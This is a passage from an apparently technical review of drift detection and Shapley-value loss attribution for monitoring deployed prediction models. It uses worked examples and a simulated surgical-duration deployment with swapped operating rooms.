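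The inputs would reveal more about the swap if the two rooms had different uses. Suppose that surgeons operate on cataracts in A and replace hips in B, and that the record includes the type of procedure. After the swap, hip replacements appear in A for the first time. The share of procedures in each room and the share of each type stay the same, so tests of single features miss the swap. But the joint distribution of rooms and procedures has changed, and a simple table of one against the other would show it. MMD or a classifier could also detect the change in principle, although changing one field in 4 per cent of records has little effect on the distances between patients described by 2,185 features.

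Kulinski, Bagchi and Inouye (2020), in *Feature Shift Detection*, designed a test for this type of change. They consider an attacker who controls one sensor in a network and replays its old readings. The sensor's own distribution looks normal, but its readings no longer fit those of its neighbours. In each of the two windows, the test estimates every feature's distribution given all the other features. It then measures how much each feature's two estimates differ.

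In simulations with 25 sensors, tests of single features almost never found the attacked sensor. The best conditional test found it more often when the other sensors revealed more about it. Kulinski and colleagues measured this by mutual information, which is zero for independent sensors. The test found the attacked sensor in 96 per cent of attacks when the mutual information was 0.2, in 55 per cent at 0.05 and in 13 per cent at 0.01.

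This limitation is awkward for a hospital because the conditional test has the least information for detecting the swap when the swap is potentially most harmful. That happens when the room carries information that nothing else in the record supplies. If other features largely determine the room, the test can detect the swap, but a model could also have learned to predict durations from those features, in which case the swap may do little damage.

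Natural drift also makes attacks harder to detect. Kulinski and colleagues repeated their test on data about household energy use, gas sensors and deaths from COVID-19. With the usual thresholds, the test always raised an alarm, whether or not there had been an attack. When they set the thresholds to allow for ordinary changes over time, the test detected only 9, 2 and 0 per cent of attacks on the three data sets. The same version detected 96, 100 and 83 per cent when they shuffled the data to remove the drift. A test that performs well on artificially stable data may therefore be of little use in a hospital where patients and schedules change every month.

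### What detectors can guarantee

*On the Hardness and Necessity of Supervised Concept Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues, 2023) gives a mathematical result that seems to favour input tests. The paper defines a detector as universal if, given enough data, it is more likely to raise an alarm on any stream that has changed than on any stream that hasn't. Universal detectors exist for changes in the distribution of the features, and also for changes in the joint distribution of features and outcomes if the engineer treats the outcome as one more column of data. No universal detector exists for concept change alone, even when every outcome is known.

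A detector of concept change must compare outcomes for matching inputs. If features such as age and blood pressure are continuous, the current window may contain no patient exactly like any in the reference window. A difference in outcomes could then mean that the relation between features and outcomes has changed, or that an intricate but unchanged relation gives different outcomes for slightly different patients. No finite sample can exclude every unchanged relation of that kind. Useful tests become possible with further assumptions, such as a relation that varies smoothly. Matching is also easier when a feature has only a few values, such as the names of operating rooms.

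Many detectors avoid the comparison by monitoring a model's errors. Hinder and colleagues prove that, for any sufficiently simple type of model that classifies cases as yes or no, errors and concept change can come apart in two ways:

- **The concept changes but the loss does not.** Suppose a model must give the same answer for four kinds of patients, and the correct answers are yes, yes, yes and no. Its best answer is yes, with one error in four. If the correct answers become no, yes, yes and yes, the best answer and the error rate stay the same.
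- **The loss changes but the concept does not.** Suppose a straight line fits the relation between age and risk well among young patients, but the relation curves at higher ages. If older patients arrive, the errors increase even though the relation is the same as ever.

Their experiments suggest that this problem also arises in practice. One experiment used streams built from blocks of 250 cases and counted alarms in seven half-blocks where nothing had changed. On electricity price data, the popular error-based detector DDM, combined with a nearest-neighbour model, raised alarms in an average of 5.4 of the seven half-blocks. The input-based detector ShapeDD averaged 0.2. ShapeDD also detected the concept change in 72 per cent of runs, but the inputs changed at the same moment, so this does not contradict the argument about unchanged inputs. The models in this experiment were still learning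 as cases arrived, which may make their errors less stable than those of a fixed hospital model.

The impossibility result applies to detecting concept change, so it does not undermine a monitor that tests only for harm, such as the one by Podkopaev and Ramdas. If older patients arrive at a hospital and the model predicts badly for them, Hinder and colleagues would count an alarm as a mistake because the relation between the features and the outcome is unchanged, but for the hospital the alarm would be correct because the predictions are worse.

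### Separating the two kinds of change

Oda makes a similar criticism of error-based detectors. They may raise an alarm when unfamiliar or difficult cases arrive, and an engineer who mistakes this for concept change will retrain the model unnecessarily. This criticism is mostly about diagnosis. An alarm about a real rise in errors is not false just because covariate shift caused the rise, though the cause does affect which remedy is appropriate. Input-based detectors, by contrast, miss every pure concept change.

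Oda's alternative, which Oda (2026), in *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators*, sets out in more detail, extends the idea of training a classifier to tell two windows apart. It uses two classifiers, one of which receives only the features of each case, while the other also receives the outcome. Both guess which window the case came from, and the engineer measures their logarithmic loss on cases they have not seen. With equally large windows, a classifier that knows nothing has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. The statistic has two parts:

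- input part = ln 2 − loss of the classifier with features only
- outcome part = loss of the classifier with features only − loss of the classifier with features and outcome

If the loss is 0.60 for the classifier that uses only the features and 0.55 for the one that also uses the outcome, the input part is 0.09 and the outcome part is 0.05. The input part measures how far the features have moved, and the outcome part measures what the outcome adds once the features are known. If the relation between features and outcome has not changed, the true outcome part is zero, however much the patients have changed. The estimate can still be wrong, because a poor features-only classifier may inflate the outcome part and a poor classifier using both features and outcome may hide a real change.

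When the features of two windows barely overlap, Oda's monitor returns a third result, "incomparable". For example, if a hospital stops treating adults and starts treating children, the new data cannot show whether the old relation between features and outcome still holds for adults, so a small outcome part would not be evidence that it does.

Oda tested the monitor on artificial streams of 20,000 cases, each with one change halfway through or none. The monitor had no false alarms in 40 runs, detected every change and identified its type correctly. With so few runs, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 9 per cent. A classifier that used only the inputs also had no false alarms but missed every concept change. Four established error-based detectors had false-alarm rates between 13 and 100 per cent at their default settings.

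After a pure covariate shift, retraining used 2,000 outcomes and raised accuracy only from 89.4 to 89.6 per cent. After one type of concept change, it raised accuracy from 60.4 to 86.2 per cent. Oda's monitor also saved work, because its diagnosis led to retraining after the concept change but not after the covariate shift.

These tests were easier than finding a swap of two rooms among 2,185 features. If the inputs are unchanged and the features fully determine the outcome, the outcome part equals ln 2 times the share of cases whose correct answer has changed. Suppose the hospital records only whether a procedure lasted more than two hours, which is always true in B and never in A. The swap then changes the answer for 4 per cent of cases, and the outcome part is 0.04 × ln 2, or about 0.03. On real data from insect sensors, Oda obtained values up to 0.03 for pairs of periods with essentially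 the same conditions, so a fault of this size might not stand out.

Oda also tried the method with more features, most of which were noise. With 6,000 cases in each window and a changed answer for 30 per cent of them, a random forest worked with up to 128 features but failed at 256, where a different type of classifier worked. With 12,000 cases it worked at 512 features, the largest number tested but less than a quarter of the number in the surgical data.

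The outcome part also has to wait for outcomes. When Oda delayed them by 1,000 cases, the monitor detected concept change after 2,300 cases instead of 1,300, but the delay did not affect its detection of covariate shift. A lender that waits a year for repayments would therefore learn at once that its applicants had changed, but would have to wait the year to learn whether the same kinds of applicants had become less likely to repay.

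## Theory: dividing the loss among features

Once outcomes arrive, a team can also calculate how much each feature raises or lowers the loss.

### The Shapley formula

Lloyd Shapley published the rule in 1953 as a way to divide what a group of players gains by cooperating. In loss attribution the players are the features, and the total to divide is the change in the loss on one case. The calculation needs some background cases for comparison, usually a random sample of the training data. For any set of features S, let v(S) be the average loss when the model receives the case's own values for the features in S and a background case's values for all the others. The outcome stays the same throughout. The share of feature i is:

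φᵢ = (1/M!) × Σ [v(P with i added) − v(P)]

M is the number of features, the sum runs over all M! orderings of the features, and P is the set of features that come before i in a given ordering. A negative share means that the feature's value lowered the loss.

In every order, the successive changes lead from v(no features) to v(all features), so the shares always add up:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M = loss on the case − baseline loss

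The baseline loss is v(no features), the average loss if the hospital had used the background cases' predictions in place of the case's own. It depends on the outcome, because an unusually long operation is far from most predictions. In SHAP's *Explaining the Loss of a Tree Model*, the baseline is therefore a function of the outcome instead of a single number. Adding this baseline to the features' shares reproduces the losses of ten example cases to within a millionth.

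Under Shapley's rule, the shares add up to the total, and a feature that never changes the total gets zero. If a new model gives a feature an equal or larger effect in every combination, the feature's share does not fall. According to *Explainable AI for Trees*, Shapley's rule is the only rule with all three of these properties. They are good reasons to prefer it to other ways of dividing a total, but they don't guarantee that a faulty feature gets the largest share.

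### A worked example

Suppose a model predicts 100 minutes for a procedure, plus 30 if it takes place in room 6 and 20 if the patient has general anesthesia. There is one background case, with neither. A patient has general anesthesia in room 6 and the procedure lasts 150 minutes, exactly as predicted. The loss for each set of features is:

- neither feature: (150 − 100)² = 2,500
- room only: (150 − 130)² = 400
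- anesthesia only: (150 − 120)² = 900
- both: (150 − 150)² = 0

If the room is added first, it changes the loss by 400 − 2,500 = −2,100. If it is added after anesthesia, it changes the loss by 0 − 900 = −900. The room's share is the average of the two, −1,500. The same calculation gives anesthesia a share of −1,000, and the two shares add up to −2,500.

Now suppose that someone swaps the names of rooms 6 and 13 in the software, and that the model adds nothing for room 13. A patient who has general anesthesia in room 13 for 120 minutes now appears in the record under room 6. The model predicts 150 minutes and the loss is 900. The room's share is +300 and anesthesia's is +200. The swap affects the procedures in both rooms:

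| Actual room and duration | Room in the record | Loss | Share of the room 6 feature | Share of anesthesia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room 6, 150 minutes | 6 (correct) | 0 | −1,500 | −1,000 |
| Room 6, 150 minutes | 13 (wrong) | 900 | 0 | −1,600 |
| Room 13, 120 minutes | 13 (correct) | 0 | 0 | −400 |
| Room 13, 120 minutes | 6 (wrong) | 900 | +300 | +200 |

Among procedures recorded in room 6, the room's share changes from −1,500 to +300, so a feature that used to reduce the loss now increases it. But the error also raises anesthesia's share, although anesthesia is recorded correctly. For the 120-minute procedure, anesthesia's share rises by 600 and the room's by only 300. An engineer who examined only this procedure might check the anesthesia field first.

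Averaging corrects this. For the 150-minute procedure, the error lowers anesthesia's share by 600, so if the two kinds of procedure are equally common, anesthesia's average doesn't change, and the room's average accounts for the whole increase in the loss. The changes in anesthesia's share cancel exactly because every patient in both rooms has general anesthesia. If only one room's patients had it, some of the increase would still be attributed to anesthesia.

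### From shares to a monitoring plot

A monitoring plot follows one feature's average share over time. The share has the same units as the loss, so an engineer can compare changes in the two directly. If rooms 6 and 13 each have 2 per cent of the procedures, the swap raises the hospital's average loss by 0.04 × 900 = 36, say from 600 to 636. The room feature's average share over all procedures also rises by 36, from −30 to +6.

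The plot for the room is more sensitive because it fluctuates less. In the example, the room's share is zero for the 98 per cent of procedures recorded elsewhere, so their errors add no noise. If the prediction errors follow a bell curve, the expected rise in the average loss reaches 1.96 standard errors after about 2,100 procedures, while the expected rise in the room's average share reaches that threshold after about 260.

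That comparison assumes that the engineer already knows which plot to look at. SHAP's monitoring function plots one feature at a time, and the surgical model has 2,185 features. Correcting for 2,185 tests, as in the earlier section on averages, raises the threshold to 4.24. The room's plot then needs about 1,200 procedures, which is still fewer than the average loss needs, but by a much smaller margin. Software can apply the test to every feature and show the engineer only the plots that exceed the threshold.

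In this example, a simple chart of the average error in each room, actual minus predicted duration, would have worked as well without Shapley values. For a patient with general anesthesia recorded in room 6, the room's share of the loss equals 7,500 minus 60 times the duration in minutes, so the average error in room 6 contains the same information. Loss attribution is more useful for numerical features such as age, which have no obvious groups, and when several features affect the prediction at once.

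A problem that raises the average loss may also fail to show up in the plots. Suppose a new safety check makes every operation 30 minutes longer. If the errors used to average zero, the average squared error rises by 900. But if the background cases are a fair sample of current patients, the baseline loss also rises by 900, because the old predictions are 30 minutes too short for them as well. The features' average shares then add up to the same total as before. In a model that adds up the effects of its features, no feature's average share changes. A team that uses loss attribution should therefore also plot the baseline loss or the overall loss.

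### Computing the shares

With 2,185 features there are more than 10⁶⁵⁷ sets S, so no computer can apply the formula directly. For models made of decision trees, *Explainable AI for Trees* gives a fast and exact method, Tree SHAP, for dividing a prediction among the features. It follows the case down each tree. Where a branch depends on a feature outside S, it takes both paths and weights them by how many training cases went each way. This gives an average prediction for the tree. The model's prediction is the sum of its trees' predictions, so a feature's share of it is the sum of that feature's shares in each tree.

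Neither step works for a loss. Suppose a procedure takes 150 minutes, and half the background predictions are 100 minutes and half are 200. The average prediction is 150 minutes, so its squared loss is zero, but the average of the separate losses is 2,500 because each prediction is wrong by 50 minutes. The loss of a sum of trees also isn't the sum of their separate losses, because squaring the sum creates terms that involve several trees at once.

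Independent Tree SHAP, the method that the paper uses for losses, takes one background case at a time. Each feature can then have only two values, the patient's own or the background case's. The calculation has four steps:

1. Follow both cases down a tree. Where they go the same way, follow that path, and where they part, explore both.
2. At each leaf, use the number of features taken from each case to find the Shapley weight. This gives every feature's exact share of the difference between the two predictions.
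3. Multiply each share by the change in loss divided by the change in prediction.
4. Repeat for every background case and average the results.

The running time is proportional to the number of trees times the number of background cases times the number of leaves per tree. The paper used 200 background cases. The surgical model had 530 trees, each with at most ten successive branches and therefore at most 1,024 leaves, so the computation for each procedure requires at most about 109 million leaf visits. This is manageable for a hospital with 100 procedures a day.

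Step 3 is an approximation, but it is exact in the worked example because the effects of the two features add together. The room accounts for 30 of the 50 minutes by which the prediction exceeds the background prediction, and the loss falls by 50 for each of those minutes, so the room's share is −1,500. If general anesthesia added its 20 minutes only in room 6, step 3 would give −2,000 for the room and −500 for anesthesia, while the exact shares would be −2,300 and −200. The shares from step 3 would still sum to the correct total.

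In SHAP, the loss option works only with the setting that, like this method, breaks the links between features. The documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 random background cases. Each share is a comparison with these cases, so the choice of cases affects what the plot means. If a team replaces old cases with recent ones, the plots may jump even though the model works as before.

### Neural networks and chains of models

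*Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2021) extends step 3 to neural networks and to models that use the output of other models. It treats the system as a series of stages, ending with the loss. The method works backward from the loss, passing each input's share to the stage that produced it and dividing that share among the stage's own inputs.

For example, suppose the hospital's model uses a risk score from another model, and the score's share of the loss is −600. The patient's score is 8 points above the background case's. Age accounts for 6 of those points and blood pressure for 2, so age gets −450 and blood pressure −150. If the score's share later turned positive, the engineer could see which of the score's features was responsible.

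This also works when different companies own the models. In a simulated example, a bank's model uses a fraud score and a credit score from two other firms. The bank divides its result among its inputs and sends each firm the share attributed to its score. Each firm then divides that share among its own features. No company has to reveal its model, but all three must use the same background cases.

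Chen, Lundberg and Lee also show why one background case is usually not enough. When they explained an image classifier by comparing images with an all-black picture, dark pixels received little credit even where they mattered, because they hardly differed from the black ones. Using a random sample of 1,000 training images as the background instead largely removed this bias.

The method is fast, but it doesn't guarantee all the properties of exact Shapley values. If two models always give the same predictions but differ in internal structure, their features may receive different shares. The paper therefore recommends the method for debugging and generating hypotheses, and suggests exact methods or simpler models for high-stakes decisions. By that standard, the method is suitable for a monitor that engineers use only to decide where to look first.

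### Dividing predictions instead of losses

Prediction attribution applies the same formula to the model's output and needs no outcomes. For the squared loss, the two kinds of attribution have a simple relation:

share of the loss = share of the squared prediction − 2 × outcome × share of the prediction

In the worked example, the room's share of the prediction is +30 minutes for every procedure recorded in room 6, whether or not the record is correct. Its share of the loss is −1,500 if the procedure lasts 150 minutes and +300 if it lasts 120. The first two quantities on the right depend only on the features, so a swap that doesn't change the features' distribution can affect the plot only through the outcome.

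Chen, Lundberg and Lee compared prediction attributions with loss attributions on a model that predicts mortality from US health surveys. They trained it on data from 1999 to 2008 and tested it on data from 2009 to 2014, but switched body weight from kilograms to pounds from 2011 on. The prediction attributions kept roughly the same shape, and the fault would have been hard to see if the chart had not coloured the survey years differently. Among people who died, the loss attributions clearly showed that the incorrect body weights caused errors.

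Among people who survived, the loss attributions did not clearly reveal the fault. Higher weight lowered the model's predicted risk of death, so the false weights moved its predictions for these people closer to the true outcome. Averaging the attributions over everyone could therefore hide part of the harm, much as averaging the loss does. An input test would have been the easiest way to find this particular fault, since recorded weights more than doubled overnight.

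In a less artificial example from the same paper, the loss attributions for blood lead were much higher in the later surveys than in the training data, while the prediction attributions were similar in both. Removing the features with the highest loss attributions also reduced the average loss, but removing those with the highest prediction attributions did not.

Another option is to divide an estimate of the model's uncertainty among the features, which also doesn't require outcomes. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) trains a second model to predict the first model's uncertainty and calculates Shapley values for the second model. These values show which features make the first model uncertain, but they explain its errors only if uncertainty and error rise together.

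*SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) divides a change in the average prediction. Suppose a bank's model approves 20 per cent of applicants without a job, 50 per cent of workers with low incomes and 90 per cent of other workers. The share of applicants who have a job rises from 50 to 60 per cent, and the share of workers who have low incomes falls from 50 to 25 per cent, so the approval rate rises from 45 to 56 per cent. SHAPSHIFT changes one proportion at a time, in both orders, and attributes 5.5 of the 11 percentage points to each.

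The method finds suitable proportions from the branches of a decision tree. For other models, it uses a tree that approximates the model, and it reports how much of the change remains unexplained. In tests on 250 differences between US states and years, that remainder averaged less than 6 per cent for each type of model. A bank can use the method to learn why it approves more loans, but not whether the new approvals are mistakes.

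### Impossible patients and correlated features

Independent Tree SHAP combines one patient's features with another's, which can create patients who could not exist, such as someone with anemia and a normal red blood cell measurement. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) object that a model has learned little about such cases. Its predictions for them may be arbitrary, but they still affect the shares. Kumar and colleagues cite work in which researchers used this to hide discrimination, building models that treated real people unfairly but behaved well on the artificial combinations, so the explanations looked fair.

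The alternative, called conditioning, is to fill in missing features only with values that fit the known ones. This avoids impossible patients, but it requires a model of how all the features depend on each other. It can also give credit to features that the model ignores. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives an example with two features that are always equal, both 0 half the time and both 1 the other half. The model outputs the first feature. When both are 1, conditioning gives the second feature a share of 1/4, because knowing it reveals the first.

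Conditioning also makes the result depend on how many copies of a feature the record contains. Suppose the record holds the room as both a number and a name, each of which reveals the other. For the correctly recorded 150-minute procedure, the number and the name would each get −850, or −1,700 together, instead of the −1,500 that the room had alone. Anesthesia's share would change from −1,000 to −800, even though the predictions would not change. Kumar and colleagues conclude that both approaches have serious faults.

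Janzing and colleagues defend the method that breaks the links between features. They distinguish the true features of a person or object from the inputs that an algorithm receives. Changing an input has a definite effect on the output, whatever the causal relations in the outside world. This distinction is useful for monitoring pipeline faults. After the swap, the patient is in room 13 but the model receives room 6, and the engineer wants to know how that input affects the loss.

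In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) reply to Kumar and colleagues that the choice between conditioning and breaking the links between features depends on the purpose. In one experiment, they ranked the features behind loan applicants' predicted risk of default and set the highest-ranked ones to their average values. The predicted risk fell much faster when they ranked the features by breaking the links. In another, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and conditioning found more of those 40. An engineer who monitors a model needs to know which features drive its output, as in the loan experiment, so it is reasonable for Independent Tree SHAP to break the links.

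Dividing the loss among features does not solve the problem of correlated features. If one surgeon always works in room 6, a model may learn to add 30 minutes for the room, 30 for the surgeon or 15 for each, and these versions fit the training data equally well. If the model adds 15 minutes for each, miscoding a 120-minute procedure from room 13 as room 6 adds 15² = 225 to the loss, compared with 900 if it adds all 30 for the room. The miscoding then does less harm but is also harder to see in the room's plot. If the surgeon's operations really do become longer, which plot shows the change depends on how the model happened to divide the 30 minutes.

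*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers a different remedy, which uses knowledge of which features influence others to separate their direct and indirect effects. This could help an engineer trace a change back through related features, but for a hospital with 2,185 features, working out the causal relations would be a large project.

### Can the shares mislead?

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that even exact shares can misrepresent which features matter. A feature that determines a prediction can get a share of zero, while a feature that makes no difference to the prediction gets a nonzero share. Suppose a model predicts 110 minutes for every procedure in room 6. In other rooms, it predicts 100 minutes with general anesthesia and 140 without. The four combinations of room (6 or other) and anesthesia (general or not) are equally common. For a patient with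 general anesthesia in room 6, the room alone determines the prediction, but the room's share is zero and anesthesia's is −5 minutes.

The shares correctly add up to −5 minutes, the difference between the prediction and the average of 115. They describe how the prediction differs from that average, but the critics want to know which features were sufficient for the prediction. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) extends the criticism to models with continuous features and outputs, and reports that arbitrarily many models have misleading shares.

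The same thing can happen when the method divides a loss. Suppose procedures in room 6 used to last 110 minutes and now last 140. For patients with general anesthesia, the room's share of the loss does not change, while anesthesia's rises by 300. For patients without it, the room's share rises by 600 and anesthesia's falls by 300. If the two kinds of patient are equally common, anesthesia's average stays the same and the room's rises by 300, so the monitoring plots show the change in the right feature. As in the swap of rooms 6 and 13, the averages are more reliable than the individual cases, but if the mix of patients changed, anesthesia's rises and falls might no longer cancel out.

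According to some replies, the faults come from the quantity being divided and not from Shapley's rule. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) attributes them entirely to the function v, and *The Explanation Game* (2025) proposes a version of v that overcomes the reported problems with predictions. The criticism also applies less to a monitoring plot than to a single explanation, because the engineer compares a feature's share of the loss with its earlier values. A distortion that stays constant over time shifts the whole plot but does not create a change in it.

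Even a correct plot does not identify a cause. The room's share could rise because someone swapped the names, a new team works there or the patients have changed. Kumar and colleagues list the questions that data scientists want answered, including whether software processed a particular feature incorrectly. They think Shapley values might help guide such an investigation but doubt that the values can answer the question directly.

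They also cite a study in which many data scientists misunderstood SHAP's results but still relied on them to decide whether a model was ready for use. Another experiment found no evidence that the explanations helped people judge whether predictions were correct. Both studies concern explanations of predictions, but with loss attribution the error is already known, and the engineer can check the suspected feature against the original records.

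## A simulated hospital deployment

The evidence for the 2019 claim about monitoring comes from one experiment in *Explainable AI for Trees*. The researchers trained the duration model on the first year of the surgical records introduced earlier, which cover 147,000 procedures at two hospitals. The model consisted of boosted trees, which are decision trees added one at a time, each reducing the errors left by the ones before. The researchers then replayed the next three years as if the hospitals had been using the model, and left it unchanged throughout.

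At an even pace, this is about 100 procedures a day, or some 37,000 in the training year and 110,000 in the simulated deployment. The replay let the researchers plant a fault without affecting any patient, but it left out the effect predictions can have in a working hospital. Staff who plan around a prediction may change how long the operation takes, for example by hurrying to finish within a short slot.

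The experiment used one kind of chart to show the model's squared error, averaged over 1,000 neighbouring procedures (roughly ten days' work), and another to show a single feature's share of the loss over time. The average at each point included later procedures, so a hospital could not have drawn the same line in real time. A live chart would have to use only past procedures and would react more slowly.

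### The swapped rooms

The researchers swapped the names of operating rooms 6 and 13 two-thirds of the way through the data to imitate a common pipeline fault. The swap was not visible in the chart of overall error. The only obvious jump in that chart came at the end of the training year, because a model predicts the cases it trained on better than new ones.

The plot for room 6 did change. The room's share of the loss was negative before the swap, when the room's name improved the predictions, and positive afterwards.

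In a talk about this work, *Explainable Machine Learning with Shapley Values*, Lundberg explained that the swap matters a great deal for the two room features but "gets lost in the noise" of the overall loss, which is the dilution described earlier. He invited the audience to find the fault in the room's plot by eye, or to find an algorithm that would detect the change automatically. The experiment therefore showed that the change is visible in the plot, but it did not test a monitor that raises alarms.

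The change in the room's plot is expected from the worked example in the previous section. The result for the overall error is more informative because it shows that the effect of this kind of fault can be too small to see in that measure. The fault may also have done little harm on average, although predictions for the two rooms could have been badly wrong. Checking this would require the average error in those rooms before and after the swap.

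### Two problems that nobody planted

The plot for general anesthesia had a spike soon after the simulated deployment began. The researchers investigated and found that a broken link in the records system had left the anesthesia field blank for some procedures, so the model had no data on which of these patients had general anesthesia. The problem was temporary, and the plot later returned to normal.

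This is the study's best evidence for loss attribution, because the researchers did not know about the fault beforehand. Lundberg noted that people had already cleaned the data without finding the fault. The plot also pointed to a specific cause, which engineers could fix in the records system without retraining the model.

The third problem involved atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that doctors can treat by ablation. During the training year and early in the deployment, the atrial fibrillation feature lowered the model's loss. Its share of the loss then rose gradually until it was positive, meaning the feature was raising the loss. Ablations had become faster, which Lundberg and colleagues attribute to changes in technology and staffing, but the model's predictions were still based on the old durations.

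To check that the change was real, they compared the atrial fibrillation ablations among the first 30,000 procedures of the deployment with those among the last 60,000. If the procedures were evenly spread over time, these groups cover roughly the first 10 months and the last 20. The P-value was 5.4 × 10⁻¹⁹, equivalent to a difference of about 8.9 standard errors. It is still too small for chance to be a plausible explanation after being multiplied by 2,185 to allow for a search through every feature. The P-value does not measure how much worse the predictions became. The comparison also used data from most of the three years, so it does not show how soon a hospital could have noticed the change.

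### When the plot moves the wrong way

The atrial fibrillation plot rose because ablations became shorter. If ablations had become longer, the plot might have fallen even as the predictions got worse.

Suppose the model predicts 100 minutes for a background patient and 160 for a patient who differs only in having atrial fibrillation. The feature's share of the loss is the squared error of the 160-minute prediction minus that of the 100-minute one:

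| Actual duration | Loss | Loss without the feature | Feature's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 minutes | 0 | 3,600 | −3,600 |
| 130 minutes | 900 | 900 | 0 |
| 120 minutes | 1,600 | 400 | +1,200 |
| 200 minutes | 1,600 | 10,000 | −8,400 |

The prediction is off by 40 minutes in both of the last two rows, but the share rises in one and falls in the other. When ablations take 200 minutes, the feature is more useful than before, because leaving it out would make the prediction even worse. But the feature's effect in the model is too small, which the plot does not show. This is another reason to watch the overall loss as well.

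The share also reaches zero only when ablations take 130 minutes, and by then the prediction is already 30 minutes too long. An engineer should therefore look for a rise in the share rather than wait for it to become positive.

*Explaining the data or explaining a model?* (2020) found similar behaviour in an independent simulation of a deployed boosted-tree model, in which the relation between the features and the outcome changed over time. Each feature's share of the loss followed how strongly the feature was related to the outcome, not to the model's errors. The relation to the errors is usually more useful for monitoring because it shows which features the model now handles badly.

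### Three faults and three monitors

The experiment tested only some of the combinations of fault and monitor. In this table, "tested" means that the researchers looked for a change in a chart, and "inferred" means that the result follows from how the monitor works:

| Fault | Aggregate loss | Input drift detection | Loss attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rooms 6 and 13 swapped | Tested: no visible change | Inferred: tests of single features miss it if the rooms are equally busy | Tested: room 6's share turned positive |
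| Anesthesia field left blank | Inferred: probably too small to see | Inferred: a check for missing values could catch it | Tested: temporary spike |
| Ablations became faster | Inferred: probably too small to see | Inferred: no alarm if only the durations changed | Tested: gradual rise from negative to positive |

The chart of overall error covers all three faults, but the study directly compares it with a feature's plot only for the swap. The other two entries in that column are therefore inferred.

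Every entry for input drift detection is inferred, and each depends on details of the records. For the room swap, the result depends on whether the two rooms were equally busy and were used for the same kinds of surgery.

Counting the blank anesthesia fields each day would need no outcomes and almost no computation, and it could have raised an alarm before the first affected patient left the operating room. This weakens the case for loss attribution, since a much simpler check could have caught the only pipeline fault discovered in the study. The check would fail if the software converted blanks to "no general anesthesia" before the check ran. The recorded share of patients with general anesthesia would then have dropped, and a test of that feature's distribution might have detected the drop.

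A simulation in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) supports the inference about the ablations. It changed how one feature influences the outcome, then ran three kinds of drift monitor: a measure of distance between distributions, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test and a check of whether the usual relations between features still hold. None raised an alarm. In a real hospital, new staff or equipment might also appear in the records and cause an alarm, but the alarm would not show that ablations had become faster.

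### What the experiment did not measure

The researchers criticised input monitoring but did not run an input drift detector on the hospital data, so the experiment cannot show how many of the three faults such a detector would have caught, or how often it would have raised an alarm about something harmless. They also did not chart the average error in each room, which would probably have revealed the swap.

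The researchers also didn't measure how often loss attribution gives false alarms. They published plots for three of the 2,185 features and chose those three themselves. Some of the other plots may have moved just as much for no important reason. An engineer who spent ten seconds on each plot would need about six hours to see them all, so in practice the method's usefulness depends on how well software selects the plots worth examining.

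The researchers also knew when the swap had happened and which rooms it affected. A reader who knows where to look can easily see the change in the plot for room 6, but the plot does not show how many days a hospital would have needed to detect it. A fair test would plant many faults at random times in random features, and count the detections, false alarms and days of delay. The experiment planted only one fault, and even if it had been chosen at random, one success in one attempt would be consistent, at the 95 per cent level, with a method that detects only 5 per cent of such faults.

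Surgery is also a favourable setting for loss attribution because outcomes are known the same day. If they took a year, the anesthesia fault would have ended long before loss attribution could reveal it.

### Later trials and extensions

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on hospital records. The closest study is *Implementation and prospective performance evaluation of an intraoperative duration prediction model*, which followed a different model for ten months as it predicted the duration of operations in a real hospital. The model's average error was about 27 minutes, roughly half that of the hospital's own schedule after correction for bias, and it did not measurably worsen. The study judged drift by the average error, so it could have missed a fault like the room swap.

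Chen and colleagues, including Lundberg, later ran a test on health surveys with a planted fault, the switch from kilograms to pounds described in the previous section. They too knew in advance which feature was wrong.

An informal trial shows how easily the plots can produce false alarms. The monitoring function in SHAP splits the record after every 50 cases, uses a t-test to compare the feature's average share before and after each split, and marks a change if the difference is significant. *Use SHAP loss values to debug/monitor your model*, published in Towards Data Science, applied the function to a model that uses census data to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. The article divided the data at random into 26,048 training cases and 6,513 test cases, and treated the test cases as if they had arrived later. Nothing had changed between the two periods, but the function marked changes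 in three features. For one of them, capital gains, a direct comparison of the two sets gave a P-value of about 10⁻²⁷, far smaller than the one for the real change in ablations.

The author had used a different sample of 100 background cases for each period. The false alarms disappeared when the author used the same cases for both periods, so the different samples were the likely cause. A team that uses these plots should keep the background cases fixed.

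The function corrects its threshold for the number of features but not for the number of splits. A record of 147,000 procedures has about 2,900 splits, so a total error rate of 5 per cent at each split would produce, on average, about 147 significant results across all the plots even if nothing had changed. These would cluster, because neighbouring splits compare almost the same data. The test is also poorly suited to temporary faults like the blank anesthesia field, because it averages a short spike with months or years of normal procedures.

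Other researchers have extended the idea to models that keep learning. *Incremental Permutation Feature Importance (iPFI)* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2022) measures how much the error rises when a feature's value is replaced with one from an earlier case, and updates a running average as each outcome arrives. *iSAGE* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2023) does the same with Shapley shares of the loss. To save time, it adds the features in a single random order for each case, and the running average smooths out the results. The settings that Fumagalli and colleagues found reasonable correspond to averaging over about 200 to 2,000 cases, or 2 to 20 days of procedures at the hospitals.

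One of their tests resembles the room swap. They swapped the values of two important features, age and education, with those of two unimportant ones halfway through an artificial stream of 20,000 cases. The importance scores changed almost at once, but the model was also learning to use the features that now held the useful values. The hospital model was fixed and would have gone on using the wrong ones. A change in the plot for a model that keeps learning may therefore mean that the model has adapted successfully. In their electricity data, feature importance changed with no visible change in performance.

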